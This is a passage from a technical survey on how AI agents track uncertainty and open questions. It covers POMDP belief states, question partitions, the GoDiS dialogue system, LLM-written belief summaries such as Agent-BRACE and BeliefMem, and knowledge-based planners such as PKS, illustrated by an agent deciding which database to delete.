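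Some probabilities have no good source. Nobody has recorded how often this user means A by "the old staging database", so the 60% above is a guess, though it could be mistaken for a measurement. Brice and colleagues address cases where several models are plausible "without a defensible probability distribution over them". They keep a separate belief for each model and discard a model when an observation is inconsistent with it. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the remaining models. An agent could treat "the user means A" and "the user means B" as separate models and still use probabilities for the backup check.

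### Questions as partitions of the possible worlds

The belief state in the example consists of four numbers. They imply that the agent doesn't know which database the user means, but the belief state doesn't represent that question explicitly. To measure how uncertain the agent is about the database, a program has to compare w1 + w2 with w3 + w4, and it needs to know to group the worlds this way.

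A question can supply that grouping. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question presents a choice between the propositions that count as its answers. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, treat a question as a partition of the possible worlds into non-empty cells, where every world is in exactly one cell and each cell is a complete answer.

| Question | Cells |
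|---|---|
| Which database does the user mean? | {w1, w2} and {w3, w4} |
| Does A have a backup? | {w1, w3} and {w2, w4} |
| Does the database the user means have a backup? | {w1, w3, w4} and {w2} |

A question is closed when all the worlds the agent considers possible lie in one cell, and open when they fall in two or more. If the user says "B", only w3 and w4 remain. This closes the question of which database the user means and, because B has a backup, the question of whether that database has one. Whether A has a backup is still open, but the deletion no longer depends on it. A program can work all this out from the cells.

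For a belief with probabilities, the test needs a threshold, since unreliable observations seldom reduce a world's probability to exactly zero. The agent might treat a question as closed once one cell's probability reaches 99%. A question can be closed with the wrong answer. An agent that wrongly believes that A is backed up nightly has ruled out w2 and w4, so the backup question is closed for that agent.

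Partitions also show that a belief state can leave many questions open without identifying the few that the agent needs to answer. Four worlds can be partitioned in 15 ways. One partition puts all the worlds in a single cell and does not represent a question. The other 14 do, and all of them are open in the example, including the useless question of whether exactly one of "the user means A" and "A has a backup" is true. Sixteen worlds can be partitioned in more than ten billion ways.

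A belief state doesn't rank the open questions either. Before the check, the backup question was more uncertain, at 50–50 against 60–40, but deleting the wrong database would do more harm than making an unnecessary backup. That difference in harm is in the reward function R. A belief state also doesn't show who could answer each question. In a POMDP, that information is in the observation function O, where the results of the actions "ask the user" and "query the backup system" depend on different facts.

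Partitions don't fit every question an agent might record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* (2026) discusses conditional questions, such as "If the user means A, does A have a backup?" The answer "if they mean A, it has one" fits w1, w3 and w4, while "if they mean A, it doesn't have one" fits w2, w3 and w4. Both answers fit w3 and w4, so they don't form a partition. If the user turns out to mean B, the question no longer applies, and it hasn't received the kind of answer it asked for. An open-question record could use a separate status for this, such as "no longer relevant".

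Questions that need only one of several good answers are another problem. Suppose the agent knows that exactly two of three servers hold a copy of A, and needs the name of one that does. Learning that any one server has a copy is enough. These answers also overlap, because any two of them could be true together. In partition theory, a complete answer to "which servers hold a copy?" would name both servers, so an agent that followed the theory would keep looking after finding what it needed.

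Inquisitive semantics, a more recent theory, avoids this by defining a question by the information that would resolve it. If some information resolves the question, any stronger information must resolve it too. *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions* (Ciardelli, 2017) compares this with the common view that a statement's meaning is the conditions under which it is true. An agent should therefore store a test for when a question is resolved, since a list of mutually exclusive answers isn't always adequate.

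### Questions as data in a dialogue system

Around 2000, researchers in Gothenburg built GoDiS, a dialogue system that answered enquiries in areas such as travel booking and stored its questions explicitly. Staffan Larsson developed the approach, issue-based dialogue management, in his 2002 doctoral thesis, drawing on the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's idea that speakers keep track of the questions under discussion. *Information states and dialogue move engines* (Larsson, Cooper and colleagues, 2000) describes a record with a private part, which holds the system's plan and next actions, and a shared part, which holds the facts established so far and a stack of questions under discussion. Update rules change the record when their conditions hold. For example, if the user's latest remark answers the question on top of the stack, a rule removes the question and adds the resulting fact.

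In *Issues Under Negotiation* (2002), Larsson extends the record so that each open issue is stored with the answers under consideration. His example is a flight booking. The user asks for flights to Paris on 13 June. The system finds two in its database and offers them, and the user takes the one at 07:45. The record changes as follows:

| Part of the record | After the system offers the flights | After the user chooses |
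|---|---|---|
| Open issue | Which flight does the user want? | None |
| Answers under consideration | The 07:45 flight; the 12:00 flight | None |
| Shared facts | Destination, date, both departure times | The same, plus the flight the user wants |
| Next action | Find out which flight the user wants | Find out the credit card number |
| Rest of the plan | Find out the credit card number; book the ticket | Book the ticket |

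Offering a flight adds a possible answer but doesn't settle the issue. Larsson separates accepting something as an option from accepting it as the solution. A database agent needs the same distinction, because a user who agrees that B is a candidate hasn't agreed to delete B.

Stored questions also let the system interpret answers that arrive early. If a user opens with "flights to Paris" before the system has asked anything, it searches its ready-made plans for one whose questions the remark would answer. It finds a plan that asks how and where the user wants to travel. It moves each of these questions onto the stack, records the user's answer and removes the question. Then it asks where the user is travelling from, which the remark didn't cover.

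The wording of a question can matter as much as its cells. "Which of the two should I delete?" and "Which of the two should I keep?" divide the worlds in the same way, since the answer to either settles the other. But the reply "B" means delete B in the first case and keep B in the second. Groenendijk and Stokhof make the same point with the questions of who will and who won't go to a party. An agent that stored only the partition could delete the database that the user wanted to keep. GoDiS instead stores a question as a formula with a gap, such as "the user wants flight x", and the short reply fills the gap.

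Larsson also considers who has the information and who may decide. In a travel agency, the customer knows the destination, the agent has the timetable, and the customer alone chooses the flight. The two roles make this clear, so no separate field is needed to record it. With more people involved, it is less obvious. *Steps towards Multi-Party Dialogue Management* (2008) extends the approach to groups, provided the system can tell whether a question is for each person or for the group as a whole. If three engineers share a database, "May I delete it?" could require three answers or one.

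The Gothenburg papers demonstrate a design but do not measure its benefits. Larsson invented the flight exchange to illustrate an extension he was still implementing, and the 2000 system could process only a narrow range of typed sentences. Neither paper compares GoDiS with a similar system that lacks explicit questions.

### Whether a correct belief state is enough

If a belief state is a sufficient summary of the past, a separate list of questions seems redundant. POMDP planners can also gather information without one. In a standard test problem, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one. It can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the best policy Kaelbling and colleagues computed, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, which makes it about 97% sure. If listening is only 65% reliable,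 the required difference rises to five. The program computed this policy from the rewards and probabilities, although nobody gave it the question "Where is the tiger?" or labelled listening as a sensing action.

Kaelbling and colleagues also object to planners that mark facts only as known or unknown. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock might sensibly try it before looking for more information, but an "unknown" mark doesn't show how sure the agent is. The same objection applies to an open-question record that has only a status, because the record would look the same whether the user almost certainly meant a particular database or the database was picked at random.

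These are good reasons to keep probabilities, but they don't make explicit questions unnecessary. The sufficiency guarantee assumes a correct model and an exact belief, and getting the best reward also requires an optimal policy. An agent with dozens of unknowns usually can't obtain any of the three. The guarantee also covers only the agent's own reward. A person who has to approve a deletion can't check a table of a million probabilities, but can read "Which database does the user mean?" and see that nobody has answered it.

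Chattopadhayay and Halder replace the text log with a program that computes the belief outside the language model and shows the model only the resulting probabilities, never the history. They argue that this makes the agent auditable, since an operator can inspect the full belief at every decision. On the tiger problem and a simulated network attack, the agent collected more reward and had better-calibrated beliefs than several agents that worked from text. A belief over two tiger positions is easy to inspect, but with a million possible worlds an operator would have to choose which sums of probabilities to look at, and each choice is in effect a question.

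A list of questions can't replace the belief state either. Suppose the agent stores only the 60% probability that the user means A and how strongly a "found" report counts against A. It then runs the backup check twice, with independent errors, and gets "found" both times. Updating all four worlds lowers the probability of A to 42%, but applying the stored strength twice lowers it to 35%. The 35% is too low because the first report already made a backup of A more likely, so the second report is less surprising and should count for less.

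An agent can avoid both problems by calculating with the belief state and defining its questions over it. The status of a question then comes from adding up the probabilities of the worlds in each cell, so it always matches the belief state. The record adds the question's wording, the possible sources of an answer and the steps that depend on the answer, none of which the probabilities contain. This still requires a model of the environment small enough to compute with. Without one, an agent has to estimate its beliefs some other way, for example by having a language model write them as text.

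## Belief states that language models write as text

A language model can state in words what it believes a user means by "the old staging database", even though nobody has a table of probabilities for the possible meanings. Several research groups have replaced the agent's growing log with a short text about the state of the world, which the model rewrites after every observation. They call this text a belief state, although most versions contain no probabilities.

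### The rewriting loop

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, use a simple form of the loop, with two calls to the model at each step:

1. **Update.** The model reads the task instructions, its previous belief text, its last action and the result. It then writes a new belief text, which should include all important new information and no plans.
2. **Act.** The model reads the instructions and the new belief text, and chooses an action. It doesn't see any earlier actions or results.

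After the database agent lists the server's contents, its text might read, "The server has databases A and B, and either could be the old staging database." The listing doesn't appear in later calls, so the agent loses anything the text leaves out.

Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and simulated customer service. By the twentieth step, the belief texts averaged 21% to 52% of the length of the full history, depending on the model. But on many tasks, success was lower than when the same model read the full history, by up to 58% for R1, 50% for V3 and 17% for Gemini. Many of these failures happened because the model omitted facts or got them wrong. For example, a model might wrongly assume that a secret code had no repeated characters, or invent a memory of an earlier turn. A model that has only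 the belief text can't reread the history to catch such a mistake, so it has to wait for a result that contradicts it.

A belief text can list several possibilities. In Combination Lock, a game in which the agent must find a three-character code, a good text lists the characters still possible at each position. These lists can still lose information. Suppose the agent guesses 1-2-3 and learns that the code contains a 1, though not in first place, and no 2 or 3. Seven digits remain possible in first place and eight in each of the others. The lists leave out that a 1 must be in second or third place, so if digits can repeat, they allow 448 codes, of which only 105 contain a 1.

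ABBEL's prompt doesn't require the model to list alternatives or say how likely they are. It also doesn't tell the model to list questions on which the agent has no information yet, such as whether a backup exists.

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the belief a fixed structure. The belief holds the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions now available, and any past observations the model has saved. On AgentGym, a collection of simulated environments, a model trained to use this structure completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system.

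Much of that gain may come from the training method, which also teaches the model to skip actions that don't advance the task. In a separate test on household tasks with a smaller model, this training and a related filtering step raised success from 48.5% to 84.5% while the model still read the full history. Switching to PABU's belief added 5.5 percentage points and halved the text the model had to read.

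Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their belief isn't a probabilistic estimate. It records what the agent has tried but has no field for what might be true. In the staging database example, the stage would be "identify the database", and the saved observations might include the listing. Once the agent picks A and moves on to "delete A", no field records that B was also a candidate.

### How a summary loses a possibility

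Suppose the database agent writes these three belief texts in a row:

- "The old staging database is probably A, though B also fits."
- "The old staging database is probably A. The backup system is reachable."
- "The old staging database is A. The backup system is reachable."

The second text drops B and the third drops "probably". Each looks like a reasonable summary of the one before, but together they turn an open question into a fact without any new evidence. The model can't recover B from the third text.

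*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls one consequence a self-reinforcing error. In its example, an agent stores "API X failed" after its requests to an online service time out several times. The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary.

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-BRACE* that prose summaries reduce a distribution over possible states to a single best guess. Summaries tend to do this but don't have to, since the first text above keeps both candidates. However, an ordinary summary format doesn't require the next version to keep them.

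### Labelled claims in Agent-BRACE

Agent-BRACE splits the agent into two models. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, and writes a list of short claims, each about one fact and with one of seven labels. The policy model chooses the next action from the goal, this list and the latest observation. The belief model may not write plans. Its instructions define the labels, and Singh and colleagues assign probabilities to at least five of them when they score the claims:

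| Label | When the belief model should use it | Probability used in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it this turn | 1.0 |
| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it | Not stated |
| Probable | The goal or a strong pattern suggests it | 0.75 |
| Possible | The agent hasn't been there but has some reason to believe it | 0.50 |
| Unlikely | The agent has searched nearby and found no support | Not stated |
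| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it | 0.25 |
| Unknown | There is no evidence | 0.0 |

In one cooking game, the agent stands in a pantry with a closed door. Its list marks the agent's location in the pantry as "confirmed", an exit to the south as "possible" and the cookbook's location as "unknown". After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes "confirmed", while the cookbook's location stays "unknown". The cookbook entry is close to an open-question record because it states the question and its status, but it has no identifier or list of dependent steps, and the belief model has to write it again every turn.

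Singh and colleagues present this example as a correct record of uncertainty, but the list also marks as unknown something the agent has already learned. The game has told the agent that the pantry shelf is empty, and one claim describes the shelf as "currently empty as observed". The next claim still describes whether the shelf holds anything as "unknown".

Both models start from the same small language model and learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The policy model earns a reward only for completing the task. The belief model's reward has five terms:

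- **Tracking** measures whether the list takes in the new observation. It equals [new facts recorded ÷ (new facts recorded + new facts missed)] × [1 − (outdated claims ÷ all claims)].
- **Correctness** is the share of checkable claims that are correct. A claim with a true fact but a badly chosen label counts as half.
- **Diversity** measures how evenly the labels are spread, from 0 if all claims have the same label to 1 if the labels appear equally often.
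- **Success** is positive if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Format** cancels the whole reward if the list breaks the required structure.

The total is format × ¼ × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success). A larger language model judges tracking and correctness. It judges correctness by comparing the claims with the true state of the game.

The agents trained on one type of text game, in which they explore rooms and collect objects, and were tested on that type and two others, a treasure hunt and cooking. The table gives average success in percent for two base models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion:

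| Agent | 3B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to act from the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with a fixed belief model | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary from a fixed model | 39.4 | 45.3 |

Singh and colleagues report that Agent-BRACE beat the strongest baseline trained with reinforcement learning, which acts from the full history, by 14.5 points with the 3B model and 5.3 points with the 4B model. PABU scored slightly higher than that baseline with the 3B model, so Agent-BRACE's lead over the best competitor there was 13.3 points. The advantage also varied by game, and on cooking the 4B version of Agent-BRACE scored 69.0%, below the full-history agent's 75.5%.

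To show the value of keeping uncertainty, the paper compares Agent-BRACE with the plain summary, which scored more than 33 points lower. But the summarising model received no reinforcement learning, so the gap also includes the benefit of training. A fairer comparison is with the version whose belief model also stayed fixed, which scored 11 to 12 points higher than the summary. Marking facts only as known or unknown lowered the score by 4.5 points with the 3B model and 14 with the 4B model, so the intermediate labels seem to help the agent choose actions.

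### What the labels measure

The scale puts "unknown" below "doubtful", which confuses having no evidence with having evidence against a claim. If the agent has never checked whether a job reads from A, it should label that claim "unknown". A program that converted this label to a probability of 0 would treat the claim as false and allow the deletion. It would be applying the closed-world rule, which the "unknown" label should prevent.

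"Unknown" also differs from the other labels because it applies to a question, such as whether A has a backup. Labels like "probable" and "doubtful" apply to a statement that can be true or false, such as "A has a backup." Since a question has no probability, an open-question record stores the question's status separately from the probabilities of its answers.

The conversion affects the paper's evidence on calibration, which uses the Brier score. For n claims, where pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i and yᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the score is:

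Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If "probable" is read as a probability of 0.75, a claim with that label adds (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 to the sum of squared errors if it is true and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it is false. Giving every claim a probability of 50% always results in a score of 0.25.

Agent-BRACE's score, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes this as well below the 0.25 of random guessing, but 0.28 is higher and therefore worse. The score is poor partly because the scoring gave claims labeled "unknown" a probability of 0, although the judge found 68% of them true in the early steps and 54% in the later ones.

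The improvement is also weak evidence of how well the model handles uncertainty. Over the same steps, the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%. At least 95% of these were true, so they add at most about 0.05 each on average. The average for the other claims must have been about 0.5 at the start and slightly higher at the end. The overall score fell because the agent had directly observed more facts, while its remaining claims scored no better.

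Singh and colleagues find that the labels are mostly underconfident, and argue that this is safer than overconfidence because a hesitant agent keeps looking. Whether it is safer depends on how the claim is worded. Underconfidence in "A has a backup" leads to an unnecessary check, but underconfidence in "a job still reads from A" makes deleting A look safer than it is.

The diversity reward may contribute to this underconfidence, because it favours varied labels regardless of the evidence. If the agent has directly observed seven facts and correctly labels them all "confirmed", correctness is 1 and diversity is 0. If it changes one label to "probable", correctness falls to 6.5/7, or about 0.93, but diversity rises to about 0.21. The less accurate list therefore receives more reward, provided the other terms stay the same.

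The reward may still be useful. When Singh and colleagues removed tracking, correctness, diversity and format from the 4B model's training, average success fell to 60.8%. When they removed only tracking and correctness, it was 75.3%. Diversity and format therefore seem to matter for success, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

The judge for the correctness reward is given the true state of the game but not the agent's observations. One example of a badly chosen label in its instructions is "unknown" for something directly observable in the true state. An agent that honestly reports not knowing where the cookbook is may therefore lose credit because the true state shows where it is.

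The topics the list must cover are also largely set by hand: the agent's location, the exits, relevant objects, what the agent is carrying and its progress. When Singh and colleagues removed both this structure and an initial round of training on examples from a stronger model, average success fell from 79.3% to 69.3%, below the 74.0% of the agent that used the full history. They call the loss from removing the structure minor, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the ten-point loss came from that change alone. For a database agent, someone would have to make "what reads from this database" a topic in advance, or rely on the model to think of it.

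### Several conclusions in memory

BeliefMem, a system by Liao and colleagues, stores several possible conclusions about the same subject in a database outside the model, each with its own score. For the failing service, it could hold both "API X is down" and "API X is limiting requests". When the agent retrieves the subject, it gets the competing conclusions with their scores.

A language model estimates how strongly each observation supports a conclusion, as a number Δ between 0 and 1. The system then updates the conclusion's score p with a rule called noisy-OR:

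new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

If "the user means A" has a score of 0.7 and a new message supports it with Δ = 0.5, the score rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The rule treats each observation as separate evidence, so a rumour that appears in two messages counts twice.

Conflicting evidence changes the scores much more abruptly. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9, however weak its support, and any older conclusion it contradicts drops to 0.25. Under these rules, a single vague hint that the user means B would put B at 0.7 and A at 0.25, even if A had reached 0.97. Liao and colleagues describe the scores as confidence values for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities. The scores for competing conclusions don't have to add up to 1.

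On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory system and 22.4% without memory. When the system kept only the most likely conclusion on each subject, the completion rate fell to 28.7%. When it kept all the conclusions but hid their scores, the rate was 51.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the alternatives, and a smaller part came from the scores.

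The system built its memory for this test from recordings of successful runs before the evaluation began. The alternatives were therefore about lessons from earlier tasks, not about where things were in the current house. BeliefMem also stores only conclusions that some observation supports. If the database agent has seen nothing about backups, the memory has no entry for them and doesn't mark the question as open.

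### A correct belief and the ability to produce one

An agent with a belief text can fail because the text is wrong or because a correct text doesn't help it choose an action. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, isolate the second possibility by giving the agent a belief it didn't have to produce. For each of three simulated environments, they wrote a program that tracks where objects might be. In ALFWorld, the program starts with equal probabilities for every place the game could have put the object. It removes each place the agent searches without success and rescales the remaining probabilities. The agent can ask "where is the spray bottle?" without penalty and receives a ranked list of places with their probabilities.

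The language models themselves stayed unchanged. Access to the belief generally helped, especially on tasks that were hard for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models tested, already solved most tasks in two of the environments and became only slightly more efficient there. It improved substantially in the third, a grid world where the agent sees only part of the map.

Two further comparisons show which parts of the belief matter. In the first, the program reported only what the agent had already seen, and answered that any other object hadn't been observed yet. The two smaller models did worse with this memory than with the full belief. In the second, the researchers made some hiding places much more likely than others and gave one group of agents the possible places in random order, without probabilities. These agents eventually succeeded about as often as those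 given probabilities, but took longer. As with BeliefMem, much of the benefit came from the list of possibilities.

The program also gave the agent knowledge it otherwise lacked about where the game places objects, and part of the benefit came from this knowledge. In one task, the agent needed an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the belief, Sonnet used up its steps searching other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With it, Sonnet received a list of valid places and eventually looked in the garbage can. Kumar and colleagues say that their study shows the value of accurate beliefs but not how an agent could learn them.

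Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine also supplies the belief from outside the language model, using a separate program to run the Bayes update. They tested three GPT-4o agents on a problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. One agent used the engine, one kept its own belief in prose, and one had no belief. The agent with the engine opened the right door in 38 of 40 games, and the other two each did so in 32.

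Both of the other agents opened a door immediately in every game, relying on one reading that is right 85% of the time, so keeping a belief in prose made no difference to the result. The right door earns 10 points and the tiger loses 100, so opening at that point is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, whereas listening again loses 1 point. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average.

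This evidence is limited. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same set-up again, the engine's agent succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84%, close to the others' 80%. They ran only two of the six comparison agents they had planned, and left out the ReAct agent that reads the full log. Their abstract reports better returns and calibration on a simulated network attack as well, but the detailed results don't support this. The agent with a prose belief had the highest average return there, though the differences were within the margin of error, and it also had the best Brier score. (The paper adds up the squared errors over all possible states, so its Brier scores aren't comparable with Agent-BRACE's.)

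Producing a correct belief is the harder part, and training can help. In Agent-BRACE, training the belief model along with the policy model raised average success by more than 20 points compared with keeping the belief model fixed. In Combination Lock, Lidayan and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model an extra reward whenever its text listed exactly the characters still possible at each position. The model averaged 9.0 wrong attempts, compared with 9.7 for a model trained with the full history and 10.8 when trained without the extra reward.

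Both methods need something to check the belief against. A game can provide its true state, and a program can compute which codes remain possible, but a database agent has no such source for what its user means. Lidayan and colleagues also tried a reward that needs only the agent's own history. It measures how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from the new belief text, together with the previous text and action. They used it on programming tasks in which the agent has to question a simulated user about an incomplete request. The share of software tests passed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%, compared with 51.9% for a model with the full history. This reward encourages the model to preserve what the user said, but it doesn't check whether the model has interpreted it correctly.

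## Plans that include steps for finding out

Once an agent has recorded an open question, its plan can include a step to answer it. For example, it might plan to ask the user which database they mean by "the old staging database" and then delete that one. When it makes this plan, it doesn't yet know which database its second step will delete.

### What an agent must know before it acts

Robert Moore's paper *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, part of the report *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985), uses the example of a locked safe. To open it, a person has to be able to turn the dial, which almost anyone can do, and has to know the combination. A planner that checks only physical preconditions would wrongly count almost anyone as able to open the safe. Someone who doesn't know the combination but has it written on a piece of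 paper can plan to read the paper and then dial.

Moore argues that an agent in this position doesn't know which action its plan describes. It may know that dialling the combination would open the safe, but not which numbers to dial. Similarly, the database agent knows that deleting the old staging database would satisfy the user, but not whether that database is A or B. Moore points out that everyday commands can have this problem too. A robot told to "move my favorite block back to its original position" needs to know which block and which position.

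In Moore's theory, an agent can achieve a goal by performing an action if it knows what the action is and knows that the action would achieve the goal. For a plan with several steps, the agent initially needs to know only what to do first and that, after doing it, it will be able to achieve the goal with the rest of the plan. The database agent meets this condition if it can rely on the user to reply, because it knows how to ask and knows that it will learn from the reply which database to delete.

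### Knowing that, knowing whether and knowing a value

Planning to find something out involves three kinds of knowledge. In the table, K means "the agent knows that", p is a statement and t is a description such as "the database the user means".

| Kind of knowledge | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that | Kp | The agent knows that A has a backup |
| Knowing whether | Kp ∨ K¬p | The agent knows whether A has a backup |
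| Knowing a value | ∃x K(t = x) | The agent knows which database the user means |

Before the agent queries the backup system, it can know that the query will reveal whether a backup exists, even though it can't know the answer yet. This is enough for a plan with a separate branch for each answer.

The order of K and ∃x matters when expressing that an agent knows a value. If t is the database the user has in mind, K(∃x t = x) means only that the agent knows the user has some database in mind, while ∃x K(t = x) means that the agent knows which database that is. The second formula is true when t is the same database in every possible world that fits the agent's knowledge.

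Another description of the same thing may not help the agent identify it. In one of Moore's examples, John knows that Mary and Bill have the same telephone number, but this doesn't tell him the number. Similarly, if the user replies "the one the contractor set up", the agent still can't act unless it knows which database that was. The possible answers in an open-question record should therefore be names that the delete command accepts.

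### Conformant plans, contingent plans and replanning

Suppose the user has confirmed that they mean A. The goal is to delete A and have a backup of it, but the agent doesn't know whether a backup already exists. There are three common ways to plan for this:

| Approach | Plan for the missing backup |
|---|---|
| Conformant | Back up A, then delete A. |
| Contingent | Query the backup system. If A has a backup, delete A. If it doesn't, back up A and then delete it. |
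| Replanning | Assume that A has a backup. Copy the backup's location into the deletion log, then delete A. If there is no location to copy, stop and make a new plan. |

A conformant plan reaches the goal whatever the answer is, so the agent never has to find out. Here, the worst result is an unnecessary backup. But some problems have no conformant plan. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) describes a robot that must make sure a window is locked. The robot knows the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases, and the robot has to check the window first.

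A contingent plan includes sensing actions and branches on their results, so it can grow quickly. *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (Carreno, Petillot and Petrick, 2022) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that must make sure two valves are closed, without knowing whether either is open. The sensing results can combine in four ways, and each further valve would double that number.

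One way to keep the plan short is to write rules about what the agent knows. Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, illustrate this with a machine that has three components. At the start, the agent knows that component 1 works only if 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of 2 and 3 is broken. For each component in turn, the program gives two instructions:

1. If you don't know whether the component works, test it.
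2. If you know that it is broken, repair it.

The agent can infer that component 1 is broken, so it repairs that component without testing it. Next, it tests component 2. If 2 works, 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs it without a test. If 2 is broken, the agent repairs it and then has to test 3. Lang and Zanuttini prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that such programs can be exponentially shorter than plans that branch only on the latest observation, but the agent has to do more reasoning while it runs the program.

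A database agent can use the same form: "If you don't know whether the database has a backup, query the backup system. If you know that it has none, make one." With an open-question record, the agent tests the first condition by checking whether the question is open.

An agent that can replan doesn't have to prepare for every answer. It plans as if its assumption were true and makes a new plan if the assumption turns out to be false. This is safe only if the agent discovers the mistake before it does something irreversible. In the table, copying the backup's location reveals a missing backup before the agent deletes A. If the plan were just "delete A", people might not notice that the backup was missing until they needed it.

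*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes optimistic plans, which reach the goal in at least one possible course of events, from secure plans, which reach it in all of them. "Secure" is their term for conformant. For a fixed number of steps, deciding whether an optimistic plan exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether a secure plan exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete in general, which computer scientists believe to be much harder. A planner that works from assumptions therefore has an easier search, but its plan is not guaranteed to succeed.

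A planner should also avoid asking questions whose answers it doesn't need. Babaian and Schmolze describe a warehouse robot that must identify every container of fragile goods bound for Boston. It knows that container B holds fragile goods, that C might, and that no other container does. It also knows that C is going to Chicago. The robot therefore needs to find out only where B is going, not whether C holds anything fragile.

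### The four databases of PKS

Petrick and Bacchus (2002), in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, built a planner called PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing). It describes each action by how it changes the agent's knowledge. The planner stores that knowledge in four databases:

| Database | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kf | Facts the agent knows to be true or false, and values it knows | B has a backup |
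| Kw | Facts whose truth the agent will know by this point in the plan | Whether A has a backup, after a query |
| Kv | Descriptions whose value the agent will know by this point in the plan | Which database the user means, after asking |
| Kx | Lists of alternatives, exactly one of which is true | The user means A, or the user means B |

PKS doesn't apply the closed-world assumption to Kf. The planner builds a plan from the beginning. At each step, it either adds an action whose preconditions it can establish or splits the plan into two branches. It can split only on a fact in Kw, because otherwise the agent would reach the split without knowing which branch to follow.

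For the missing backup, PKS could build the contingent plan as follows:

1. Deleting A requires the agent to know that A has a backup. Kf doesn't contain this fact, so the planner can't add the deletion yet.
2. The planner adds a query to the backup system. This puts "A has a backup" in Kw.
3. The planner splits the plan on that fact. In one branch, it adds "A has a backup" to Kf, which allows the deletion.
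4. In the other branch, it adds "A has no backup" to Kf. It then adds a step that makes a backup, followed by the deletion.

The planner accepts the plan only if every branch reaches the goal.

The lists in Kx can make further sensing unnecessary. In one of Petrick and Bacchus's tests, a file called paper.tex is in one of two directories. The planner produces a plan to look in one directory and, if the file isn't there, go straight to the other.

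PKS also distinguishes learning a fact from making it true. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of A and B has a backup. If a query shows that B has one, the agent can conclude that A doesn't. But if the agent makes a backup of B, it can't draw that conclusion, because A might have had one already. In that case, PKS removes the alternatives from Kx. An agent that keeps a record of open questions needs the same rule, because an action can change the answer to a question without revealing the earlier answer.

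PKS's four databases can't represent everything an agent might know. They can store "exactly one of A and B has a backup" but not "at least one of them has a backup". Petrick and Bacchus accepted such limits so that the planner wouldn't have to consider every possible world.

The benefit is clear in their version of a standard puzzle, in which an agent must disarm a bomb hidden in one of several packages by dunking the packages in toilets. The agent doesn't know which package contains the bomb or which toilets are clogged, and each dunk clogs the toilet used. With 60 toilets, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of clogged and unclogged toilets, but the differences don't matter because the agent can flush each toilet before using it. PKS planned for 100 packages and 60 toilets in less than 12 seconds. The plan is conformant because the agent never finds out where the bomb is or which toilets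 were clogged.

### Values that the agent fills in later

PKS can also solve Moore's safe problem. Reading the paper puts the combination in Kv. The dialling action takes a combination x and requires the agent to know its value by that point. The planner produces this plan:

readCombo; dial(combo)

The planner doesn't know the combination, but it knows that the agent will learn it by reading it. "Combo" is a run-time variable, a name the plan can use in a later step before anyone knows its value. The plan works for every possible combination because the agent dials the value it reads. The dialing step alone isn't a valid plan, because nothing would supply the value.

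The database agent can use the same kind of plan:

askUser; backUp(target); delete(target)

"Target" stands for whichever database the user names. Like a marked null, it refers to the same thing wherever it appears, so the agent backs up the database that it deletes. The plan also doesn't need a list of databases. If the server had 100 databases, a plan that handled each answer separately would need 100 branches.

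Petrick and Bacchus also tried a safe with 100 possible combinations and no paper. The planner took 863 seconds to produce a plan that tried the combinations until one worked. Two extra preconditions reduced this to 0.34 seconds by stopping the planner from dialling when it already knew whether the safe was open and from trying a combination it knew to be wrong. When the paper was available, the planner found the two-step plan too quickly to measure. Petrick and Bacchus (2004), in *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, note that planners limited to statements without functions or variables can't produce such a plan unless someone adds other techniques.

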